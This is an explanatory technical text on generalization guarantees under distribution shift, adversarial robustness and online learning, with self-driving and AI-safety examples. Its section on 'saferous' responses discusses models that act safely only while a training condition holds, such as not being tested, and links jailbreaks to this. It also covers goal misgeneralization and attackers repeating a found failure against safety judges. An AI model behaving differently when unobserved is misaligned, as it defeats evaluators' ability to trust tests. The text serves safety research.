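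Label shift is the easiest to correct. Suppose the detector catches 90% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1% of other images. If 5% of the test images contain a pedestrian, its error rate is 1.45%. In a city center where 50% of images contain one, its error rate is 5.5%. The engineer can calculate the new error rate without labels from the city center, because the detector flags 45.5% of the images there and only a pedestrian share of 50% gives that figure. The calculation assumes that the 90% and 1% rates are the same in the city center as in the test images.

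Concept shift can make M infinite without any visible change in the images, so unlabeled data may give no warning of it.

### A bound from unlabeled data

An engineer often has labeled images from the old distribution, called the source, and only unlabeled images from the new one, called the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this situation. For every model h in the hypothesis class,

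R_D′(h) ≤ R_D(h) + div(D, D′) + λ

The first term is the risk on the source. The second term, the divergence div(D, D′), is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree with each other on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The third term, λ, is the lowest sum of source risk and target risk that any single model in the class achieves.

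The proof uses the model g that achieves λ. The target risk of h is at most the target risk of g plus the rate at which h and g disagree on the target. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus the divergence. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong there, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most R_D(h) + R_D(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

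Disagreement between models doesn't depend on the true labels, so unlabeled samples are enough to estimate the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a linear classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does little better than chance, the estimated divergence between the two domains is small for linear models.

They tested this by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as the sources. Sources that were easier to tell apart from the target led to higher error on it, as the bound suggests. But the estimates did not guarantee any level of accuracy. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, and it was only a lower limit on the divergence, whereas a guarantee needs an upper limit. The full theorem also adds a term for sampling error,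 which is about 9 at δ = 0.01 for their classifiers, given a VC dimension of 1,601 and 6,000 unlabeled reviews from each domain. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews from each domain.

More unlabeled data would not help the engineer estimate λ, which requires knowing how well some model does on the target and therefore requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels would not need to adapt a source model. They left λ out of their experiment because one list of positive and negative words should work for all products. That is reasonable for reviews, but the unlabeled data can't confirm it. In the worst case, the inputs stay the same and every label is reversed. The divergence is then zero, but a model with no errors on the source has a target risk of 100%. The bound still holds because every model's source and target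 error rates add up to 1, so λ = 1.

*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ with a cross-domain error, which measures how often one domain's labeling rule is wrong in the other. This error also depends on the target's labels.

Many methods try to reduce the divergence by training a network to produce features with the same distribution in both domains. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, showed by a counterexample that matching features and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error. In a similar example, source inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and have label 1 if they are above 0.5, while target inputs are spread uniformly between 2 and 3 and have label 1 if they are below 2.5. The interval from 0.5 to 2.5 labels everything correctly, so λ is zero for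 the class of intervals. If the network keeps only the part of each number after the decimal point, the two domains match perfectly, but the rule "above 0.5", which labels every source input correctly, gets every target input wrong. The features removed the divergence but raised λ from 0 to 1.

### What no algorithm can do

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions are necessary when the learner has no target labels. They considered three: that the two input distributions are similar, that some model in the class does well on both domains, and that the change is a covariate shift. If either of the first two is missing, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed on the target domain, even if the other two hold.

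Two small cases show why. In the first, the source and target inputs are dissimilar. Source inputs between 0 and 1 again have label 1 above 0.5, and the hypothesis class consists of intervals. The intervals from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 0.5 to 3 both fit the source perfectly, but the first labels every target input between 2 and 3 as 0 and the second labels them all as 1. Either interval could be the true labeling, and whatever the algorithm returns is wrong on at least half of the target under one of them. Covariate shift holds under both labelings, because no input occurs in both domains.

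In the second case, no good joint model exists. The source inputs are the even numbers up to 1,000, all with label 1, the target inputs are the odd numbers up to 1,000, and the model class consists of thresholds. Any two thresholds disagree about equally often on both domains, so the divergence is at most 0.002. Yet the odd numbers may all have label 0, and the available data would be the same if they all had label 1.

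Even when adaptation is possible, it can require many examples. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about the two domains, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. Most of these examples can be unlabeled.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting gives each labeled source example the engineer already has the weight w(x) = D′(x)/D(x), the same correction used in importance sampling. She has to assume a covariate shift in which every input that occurs in use could have appeared in the sample. She also has to know the weights or estimate them from unlabeled images.

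Large weights make the estimate imprecise. Suppose night scenes make up 1% of 50,000 labeled images but 50% of the images seen in use. Each night image then gets a weight of 50 and each day image a weight of about 0.5. A common rule of thumb divides the sample size by the average squared weight, which is 25.25 here, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,980 labeled images collected in use. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) reports error bounds of this type that replace M with the Rényi divergence, which is closely related to the average squared weight.

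Reweighting can also make results worse when its assumptions fail. The impossibility paper describes pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

### Distributionally robust optimization

If the engineer doesn't know D′, she can choose a set of distributions that she believes contains it and train the model to minimize the highest risk over the set. This is called distributionally robust optimization. The resulting guarantee covers every distribution in the set, so it covers D′ if she is right that the set contains it.

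For the set of all distributions with a density ratio of at most M, the highest risk equals the average loss over the worst 1/M of the examples. With 0–1 loss, this average is M · R_D(h), up to a maximum of 1, so the density-ratio inequality cannot be improved for this set. The model with the lowest ordinary error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate, and robust training over this set can give a different model only because it uses a smoother loss.

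Another common choice is the set of distributions within a given KL divergence of D. Even a small divergence can make a rare failure common. If the failure rate under D is 10⁻⁶, a distribution only 1.06 nats away can have a failure rate of 10%. Sets that let each input move a short distance give rise to worst-case perturbations, which the next section covers.

A more informative set consists of all mixtures of a few known groups. If the detector's risk is at most 2% by day, at night, in rain and in snow, it is at most 2% in any mixture of the four, so the engineer doesn't need to predict how often each condition will occur. The engineer must have labeled examples from each group, and conditions within each group must stay the same.

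### Crises that a model can recognize but not predict

When the groups are known and only their shares change, the effect on risk has a simple formula. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher, studies an environment that alternates between calm and crisis. If π is the share of crisis examples in training and π′ their share in use, then

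risk in use − risk in training = (π′ − π) · (risk in crisis − risk in calm)

If a model errs on 5% of calm examples and 25% of crisis examples, and the share of crisis examples rises from 10% to 40%, its risk rises from 7% to 13%.

Poudel tested this on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, using models that predicted whether an index would rise or fall the next day. A classifier separated calm days from crisis days with a score of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A penalty based on the actual share of crisis days in the following two years had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the change in risk. A penalty computed from the training period alone had a correlation of 0.084, indistinguishable from zero.

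These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Poudel defined crisis days by their returns and volatility, and the classifier's features were also recent returns and volatility, so it could be expected to separate crisis days from calm ones well. The correlation of 0.729 is also partly built in, because the penalty and the change in risk both contain the factor π′ − π. The training-only penalty used the probability that a crisis day follows a calm one to estimate the share of crisis days over two years. That is a poor estimator, so its failure doesn't prove that no forecast could work.

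In general, if the training data contain only calm examples, two environments can produce identical data and differ in how their crises behave. Every learner then has excess risk in one of them that more calm data can't remove. For the detector, this means software can recognize unfamiliar conditions when they arrive and hand control to the driver, but no one can certify beforehand how often this will happen. If labeled crisis examples exist, the engineer can certify the risk in calm and in crisis separately, without forecasting how often each will occur.

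### Shift caused by the model itself

Deploying a model can change the data distribution. If a navigation service predicts that one route will be fast, drivers take it and it becomes slow. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and writes D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on D(θ), whereas a test before deployment measures the loss on the distribution that the previous model produced.

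The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data and deploy again. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the distribution it produces, so retraining would not change it. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges to such a model. Roughly, the loss must be smooth and strongly convex, and the distribution must not shift too much when the model changes. In the navigation example, the shift may be too large. All the drivers switch to the second route, the retrained model recommends the first, and the recommendation alternates forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to any online algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

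But a stable model may be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. Take a model with a single parameter θ, a loss of ½θ² − θz, and outcomes z that average 0.75θ after θ is deployed. The value that minimizes the average loss on those outcomes is 0.75θ, so repeated retraining shrinks the parameter toward zero. The performative risk is ½θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at zero.

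The engineer needs examples collected while the model is in use to get assurance. A limited release provides some, but D(θ) may change again when a million drivers have the system instead of a thousand.

### Safe, or safe until a condition changes

All these methods need some information about D′. Without it, the training data can't determine what a model will do under new conditions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) applies this to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and fails in deployment, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so a model that is always safe fits the data no better than one that is safe only while E holds. The paper adds that most jailbreaks of language models can be seen as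 introducing such a condition. If a system can tell a test from real use, E could be the condition that it is being tested.

Choosing a small hypothesis class does not ensure correct predictions on unobserved inputs. In one example, the task is to learn a function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The observed values are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these values, but the first gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives f(0) = 9. Each function belongs to a class of 361 functions, so a bound based on class size is the same for both. Experience with similar problems doesn't help either, because using it to learn which functions to expect is itself a learning problem with the same ambiguity.

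They answer this by preferring short programs, as in the Solomonoff prior. If the saferous rule is the safe rule plus a 20-bit description of E, it starts with about a millionth of the safe rule's weight, and training data that fit both rules don't change this ratio. Description length depends on the programming language, so they measure it relative to all the information the learner can already access. They prove that the resulting predictor's total log loss exceeds a rival's by at most the extra information about the data that the rival's program contains, plus a constant.

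This makes the preference reasonable for prediction, but it does not guarantee safety. The safe rule may not be the shorter one. The predictor is also not computable, and Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question how far neural networks share its preference for short programs. The theorem covers only log loss. With 0–1 loss, some sequences make the predictor wrong at every step, even though one of two constant guesses, always 0 or always 1, would be right at least half the time. The theorem also limits only a total over time, so it permits a large loss when E fails.

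The simpler rule can be the wrong one, as in goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often still avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end.

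The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward on every training level. By the rule of three, 3,000 new levels of the same kind without a failure would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for either goal. A preference for simplicity might well favor running to the right, since that doesn't require recognizing a coin.

Putting the coin elsewhere in some of the training levels breaks the tie. Suppose such levels make up 2% of the levels in training and testing but all of the levels in deployment. The density ratio then falls from infinity to 50, so if the failure rate in testing is 0.1%, the failure rate in deployment is at most 5%. But the engineer will add those levels only if she anticipates that the coin might move.

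## When inputs are chosen by an adversary: robust learning

Distribution shift can happen without anyone intending it, but an adversary deliberately looks for inputs on which a particular model fails, and may create one by slightly altering an ordinary input. An error rate measured on ordinary inputs is a poor measure of this threat, so robust learning theory replaces the risk with a stricter quantity.

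### Robust risk

Let U(x) be the set of inputs that the adversary can substitute for x. For images, a common choice is every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small amount r. The robust risk of a model h is

R_U(h) = P( h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) )

for a random pair (x, y) from D. A single bad perturbation makes the whole example count as an error. If U(x) contains only x, the robust risk equals the ordinary risk.

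Risk and robust risk can differ greatly in high dimensions. Consider only images without a pedestrian, and suppose for illustration that each consists of a million independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, so that its length as a vector is close to 1,000. Suppose also that the detector wrongly reports a pedestrian in one in a million of these images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, by which half-spaces have the smallest neighborhoods of all sets with a given probability. A half-space with probability 10⁻⁶ begins 4.75 units from the center, and 99% of the images are within 7.08 units of it, because only 1% lie more than 2.33 units from the center in the opposite direction. So at least 99% of the images are within 7.08 units of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. If an adversary can move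 each image by that distance, about 0.7% of its length, the detector has a risk of 10⁻⁶ but a robust risk of at least 99% on these images.

Better ordinary accuracy hardly helps. At an error rate of 1%, the distance would be 4.65 units, and making errors 10,000 times rarer would increase it by only about half. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) trained three networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres. For each network, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible at its error rate.

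Road scenes, however, are not distributed like Gaussian noise. The proof in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) requires that the data not be too concentrated, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that real data may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension. The calculation shows that a low error rate and a robust risk near 1 can occur together, but not that they must do so on real images.

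### The extra examples that robustness can require

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a case simple enough to work out by hand. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has k coordinates and equals yθ plus independent Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown vector of length √k and the noise has a standard deviation σ proportional to k^(1/4). If the constant of proportionality is small enough, one training example (x, y) is enough for ordinary learning, because the linear classifier with weights yx has an error rate of at most 1%.

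For example, a 400-by-400 image has k = 160,000 pixels. If σ = 10 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, the classifier's score on a fresh input with label 1 averages 160,000 with a standard deviation of about 40,000, so it almost always has the right sign. An adversary who can change each coordinate by up to r = 0.25, a fortieth of the noise level, can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weights are mostly noise and their absolute values average about 8, so the score falls by about 320,000 and nearly every prediction is wrong.

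Averaging yx over ten examples reduces the noise in the weights and brings their average size down to 2.65. The adversary can then lower the score by only 106,000, and the classifier is almost always right again. The noise in the weights is σ/√n, so n must grow in proportion to σ², which is proportional to √k. Schmidt and colleagues proved that on the order of r²√k examples are enough for small constant r, and that no algorithm can beat this by more than a factor on the order of log k. Their lower bound uses only one perturbation per class, so it holds even if the adversary has never seen the classifier.

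The result depends on the data. If the coordinates can only be 1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each one to the nearer value removes a small perturbation, and one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why researchers had more success with handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly black or white, than with photographs.

### Robust Rademacher bounds and robust overfitting

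The standard defense is adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst perturbation that the training program can find for each example. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) reported that a network trained this way reached about 96% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on the test images. They bounded this kind of gap by replacing the ordinary loss with the robust loss in the Rademacher bound.

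For linear classifiers, the Rademacher complexity is provably never smaller with an adversary than without one. An adversary who changes every coordinate by r can move the score by r times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a weight vector of length 1 with k coordinates, that sum can reach √k, so the complexity grows with the dimension unless training limits the sum directly. The complexity of neural networks depends on dimension in a similar way.

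Later work did not turn this into useful certificates for deep networks. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) describes the existing bounds as vacuous in many settings. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) adds that several of these bounds apply to a substitute loss, so they do not bound the robust gap.

Training longer can also reduce robustness. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust test error fell during adversarial training, then rose while robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

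| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Early stopping alone matched the gains of almost all the newer training methods. The third column is somewhat optimistic, because Rice and colleagues used test error to choose the stopping point. Shi, Liu and Cao proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) that some large networks can fit the perturbed training data almost perfectly and still have low robust risk, if the data are clean and the classes are well separated. Their analysis still implies an unavoidable robust generalization gap.

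### Learning by leaving the class

For some very simple classes, robust training fails no matter how much data it uses. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro constructed such a class, with VC dimension 1, in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019). The construction uses 3m inputs, all with label 1, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. For each set of m of these inputs, the class has a model that outputs 1 everywhere except at m points, one in the perturbation set of each chosen input. No two models share any of these points.

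Suppose D is uniform over the 2m inputs near which one model has no flaws, so that this model's robust risk is zero. A learner's m examples include at most half of those inputs and don't determine which other inputs belong to D. Any model the learner returns from the class has m flaws. On average, at least half of them are near inputs in D, so the average robust risk is at least 1/4. By combining such classes for every m, Montasser and colleagues built a single class that no proper learner, meaning one that must return a model from the class, can learn robustly.

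But a majority vote of any three different models in this example is always right, because no two of them are wrong at the same point. The vote isn't in the class, so a learner that returns it is improper. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d, for any perturbation sets, though the sample size their proof required could grow exponentially with d.

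In 2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri) independently removed the exponential factor. They proved that on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples suffice if some model in the class has zero robust risk. Ordinary PAC learning requires the same number, up to a constant factor. Both methods train many models robustly on random parts of the sample and take a majority vote.

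In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each part keeps each example with probability 1/2. They take every example on which the vote fails when trained without it, and pick one perturbation of that example on which the vote is wrong. At least half of the models trained without the example are wrong on this perturbation, while every model trained with it is right. So a model can be wrong on r of these perturbations only if its part left out all r corresponding examples, which has probability 2^−r. If there were too many failures, the models would have to produce more distinct patterns of error than a class of VC dimension d allows. There can therefore be at most 60d failures, so the vote's expected robust risk is at most about 60d/n.

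Under the new bound, a detector with a VC dimension of 30 million would need 36 billion images to reach an expected robust risk of 5%, so the bound is as useless for large networks as the ordinary VC bound. It is also consistent with the Gaussian example, because the worst distribution for linear classifiers in k dimensions requires on the order of k examples even without an adversary, which is more than √k.

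Montasser proved that a learner that can access the model class only through robust training may need a number of training runs exponential in d, regardless of the sample size. The agnostic version of the guarantee again limits only how far the learner's error exceeds that of the best model in the class.

### Which perturbations?

These theorems hold for every U, but the learner has to know U. Even for images, the usual choice of U can miss the attacks people actually use. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study which found that people trying to get explicit images past automatic filters used conspicuous distortions instead of imperceptible ones.

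There is no agreed choice of U(x) for language models. Suppose U(x) contains every prompt that differs from x in at most two of its 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about 10¹³ prompts, too many to check individually. The set still excludes a completely reworded request. It also includes prompts in which "never" has become "always", for which the right answer may be the opposite, and a model that answers those correctly counts as failing on x. Enlarging the set makes this conflict worse. If U(x) contains every possible text, any safety judge that ever changes its verdict has a robust risk of 1. An engineer would want U(x) to contain all prompts with the same meaning as x, but nobody has a definition of that set that a program could apply reliably.

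*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) examines a weaker requirement, that the model be right on most perturbations of each input. This can reduce the number of examples needed, but an attacker looks for the perturbations on which the model is wrong. If the model is allowed to fail on 0.1% of the 10¹³ prompts, there could be up to 10 billion failures for the attacker to find.

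### What an engineer can certify when attackers adapt

For a fixed model and a stated U, the robust risk is an ordinary risk with a stricter loss, so the binomial limit for held-out tests applies. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the model's weights, because the robust loss is already the loss at the worst input in U(x).

The loss is hard to compute. Testers who search U(x) for a harmful perturbation may miss one that exists, which makes their estimate of the robust risk too low. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite many defenses that looked effective until stronger or adaptive attacks broke them. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in U(x) changes the label. It avoids this underestimate if the engineer counts every unproved case as a failure. If the verifier succeeds on 2,400 of 3,000 held-out images, the robust risk is at most about 21%, with 95% confidence. Verifiers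 have been hard to scale to large networks and datasets.

A low failure rate offers almost no protection against an attacker who isn't confined to U. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary who finds one error can repeat it. A safety judge that fails on one ordinary input in a million then fails on everything this attacker sends. Similarly, a long run of failed attempts to make a model misbehave bounds only the success rate of further attempts from the same source, which doesn't include an attacker who learns from each refusal.

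### Abstaining on suspicious inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues let the model abstain and obtained a guarantee that requires no perturbation set. The learner trains a model h on n labeled examples from D. An adversary who knows h and the learning algorithm then takes n fresh inputs from D and replaces any number of them with arbitrary ones. The learner sees this batch without labels and decides which inputs to answer.

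Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches the class for a model that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It rejects every input on which the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no such model. The true labeling rule is itself one of the candidates, so at the end h can't be wrong on many accepted inputs. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and for this reason it seldom rejects other inputs from D. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that it accepts and mislabels, and the share of the original n inputs that it would reject, are each at most

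√( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For intervals on a line, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 3.7%. For a VC dimension of 30 million, a bound of 5% would require almost a trillion labeled images and an equally large batch. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable in general.

The algorithm needs the batch because a single malicious input may look normal, whereas thousands of near-copies form a suspicious cluster. This means the algorithm can miss a rare attack. In the interval example, the guarantee allows about 1,800 wrong answers among the 50,000 inputs. A chatbot also has to reply before the batch is complete. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest reviewing rejected inputs afterward, which can help remove offensive images but comes too late for harm that cannot be undone.

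The guarantee also assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and stays the same. If the best model errs on a share η of inputs both in training and in use, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, or roughly 10% for η = 1%. The guarantee also sets no fixed limit on how much of the batch the system rejects, since all of it may be unfamiliar. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where the training data underrepresent a group of people, because the rejections would fall mostly on that group.

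Later work has mainly made such learning more efficient. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete efficient algorithms for basic classes such as half-spaces. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that an algorithm that can only accept or reject a whole test distribution can be turned into one that rejects individual inputs. Rejecting a share of ordinary inputs on the order of η allows an error rate on the order of λ/η, where λ measures how far the training and test labels are from fitting a common rule, so rejecting fewer inputs weakens the guarantee. All these methods work on a batch or a fixed test distribution. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) instead studies online learning, where the adversary chooses every input and label in turn.

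## Online learning: regret bounds without a fixed distribution

Online learning theory drops the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. Learning and use happen together, in rounds. In each round the environment picks an input, the learner predicts its label, and the environment then reveals the true label. The environment may be an adversary who knows the learning algorithm and has seen all its earlier predictions. Without a distribution there is no risk to bound, so the theory bounds the learner's total number of mistakes.

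### Mistake bounds and regret

Suppose the hypothesis class contains K models, one of which labels every input correctly. The halving algorithm keeps every model that has made no mistakes so far and predicts by majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining models were wrong too, and the algorithm discards them. After m mistakes at most K/2^m models remain. The perfect model is always among them, so K/2^m is at least 1, and therefore

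m ≤ log₂ K

The algorithm makes at most 1,000 mistakes for the class of 2^1000 models, no matter how many rounds it runs. This bound holds for every sequence of inputs and has no confidence parameter.

If no model is perfect, the algorithm may discard all of them. The theory then bounds the regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A deterministic learner can't keep its regret low, because the adversary can contradict every prediction. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, while one of the two constant guesses, always 0 or always 1, has made at most T/2. The learner must therefore randomize, and the adversary must choose the label before seeing the result of that randomization.

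The exponential weights algorithm, also called Hedge, does this with N experts, which can be models or any other sources of predictions. It gives each expert the weight exp(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is a small positive number. In each round it follows one expert, drawn with probability proportional to the weights. Let W be the sum of the weights. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, ln W falls in each round by at least η times the learner's expected loss, minus η²/8. It starts at ln N and can't end below −ηL\*, where L\* is the best expert's total loss. Adding up the rounds and dividing by η gives

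expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the regret is at most about 1,860. If the best expert makes 50,000 mistakes, the learner makes at most about 51,860 on average, so its average error rate is less than 0.2 percentage points higher than the best expert's.

### Littlestone dimension

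Nick Littlestone found in 1988 which infinite classes have a mistake bound. His result uses a complete binary tree with an input at every branching point and the two branches from it labeled 0 and 1. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some model in the class gives each input on the path the label of the branch taken. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the depth of the deepest tree it shatters.

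If such a tree has depth d, an adversary can force d mistakes by walking down it and declaring every prediction wrong. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than d mistakes when some model in the class is perfect. For each input, it splits the remaining models by the label they assign and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the dimension of the whole set, because joining their trees under the new input would give a deeper tree. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

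The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension, and it can be far larger. Threshold rules on the numbers between 0 and 1, which label x as 1 if it lies below a threshold a, have VC dimension 1, because no threshold labels the larger of two numbers 1 and the smaller 0. An adversary can start with x = 1/2. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary answers 0, so the threshold is at most 1/2, and the next input is 1/4. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary answers 1 and continues with 3/4. The adversary can keep halving the interval forever, and some threshold always fits all the answers. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, although a few hundred i.i.d. examples are enough to learn a threshold to within 5%.

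This attack requires unlimited precision. If the computer stores the threshold in 32 bits, there are at most 2³² rules and the halving algorithm makes at most 32 mistakes. The attack also fails against smoothed inputs, where the adversary chooses only a distribution for the next input and can't give any region more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, the next input lands in a given interval of length 2⁻²⁰ with probability at most 1 in 10,000. For smoothed inputs, finite VC dimension is enough to make regret grow more slowly than T.

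### When one mistake is enough

In *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, Jessica Taylor explains why these guarantees interest people who worry about AI systems in unfamiliar situations. Unlike a uniform convergence bound, an online bound holds even if an adversary picks the inputs. But we can't tell from the bound when the mistakes will occur, and one could be on a pivotal decision.

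Regret bounds have other limitations as safety guarantees. The learner needs feedback after every round, but a car that overlooks someone at the roadside may never receive feedback on that mistake. A learner can also have zero regret and still overlook cyclists if every expert overlooks them. Finally, the usual definition of regret compares the learner with the best expert on the inputs the learner encountered. After a robot destroys itself, its regret stops growing because all its actions are equally useless.

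Taylor considers active learning as a remedy. The learner looks for an input on which half the remaining models disagree with the other half and asks a person for the label. In the best case, log₂ K questions identify the right model before the learner has to make any decision. The method fails if the class contains a basic rule and many variants that each differ from it on a single input, because each question may then eliminate only one variant. Taylor expects this problem in classes of computer programs, as in Solomonoff's approach.

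In 2008 Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a framework called "knows what it knows". The learner may answer "I don't know", after which it sees the label, but with high probability all the predictions it does make must be accurate. If a finite class of K models contains a perfect one, the learner can meet this requirement by predicting only when all remaining models agree and abstaining otherwise. It never makes a mistake, and each abstention eliminates at least one model, so it abstains at most K − 1 times.

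| Class of models | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Most abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 labelings of ten inputs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,024 thresholds | 1 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 1,024 models that each flag a different single input | 1 | 1 | 1,023 |
| All thresholds between 0 and 1 | 1 | infinite | no limit |

The third row is Taylor's difficult case. A learner that predicts "not flagged" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the right model. A learner that must make no mistakes may have to abstain on almost every input. With a similar class of 2^1000 models, the first learner still makes at most one mistake, but the second may abstain up to 2^1000 − 1 times, a limit no one could ever reach. The number of abstentions needed to avoid all mistakes can therefore be exponentially larger than the number of mistakes made by a learner that is allowed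 a few.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of losses with a product of probabilities. Each factor is the probability that the agent's action in one round avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the agent's chance of surviving all T rounds. A one-in-a-million risk per round looks negligible on average, but over a million rounds it leaves a 37% chance of survival.

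The agent never observes these probabilities. It can only ask a mentor, such as a backup driver, who then shows which action to take. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. They also assume local generalization, which means that if the agent takes the action the mentor took for a similar input, its chance of survival in that round changes by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant L.

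Even so, they prove that the goal is impossible in general. For any algorithm whose share of questions goes to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so the mentor survives and the agent almost certainly does not. Their construction divides the numbers between 0 and 1 into sections and independently sets which of two actions is safe in each. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and a million inputs are spread evenly over them. The wrong action then carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds, and its chance of survival is about e^−11.25, or one in 77,000.

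The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy, the rule that determines the mentor's action for each input, belongs to a class the agent knows. This class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the inputs are smoothed. The algorithm runs exponential weights on a finite approximation of the class, asking the mentor at random times and using the answers to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every recorded input on which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. Exponential weights limit the number of wrong actions, and the distance rule limits the risk of each one. With the right settings, the product of these two bounds goes to zero.

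Convergence is very slow when the inputs have many dimensions, and a camera image has thousands or more. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)) for n-dimensional inputs. After a million rounds, this factor is 0.1 for n = 1 but 0.72 for n = 10, where reaching 0.1 would take 10⁴² rounds.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 90% chance of survival, so does an agent with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application that has no such mentor.

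### Environments with traps

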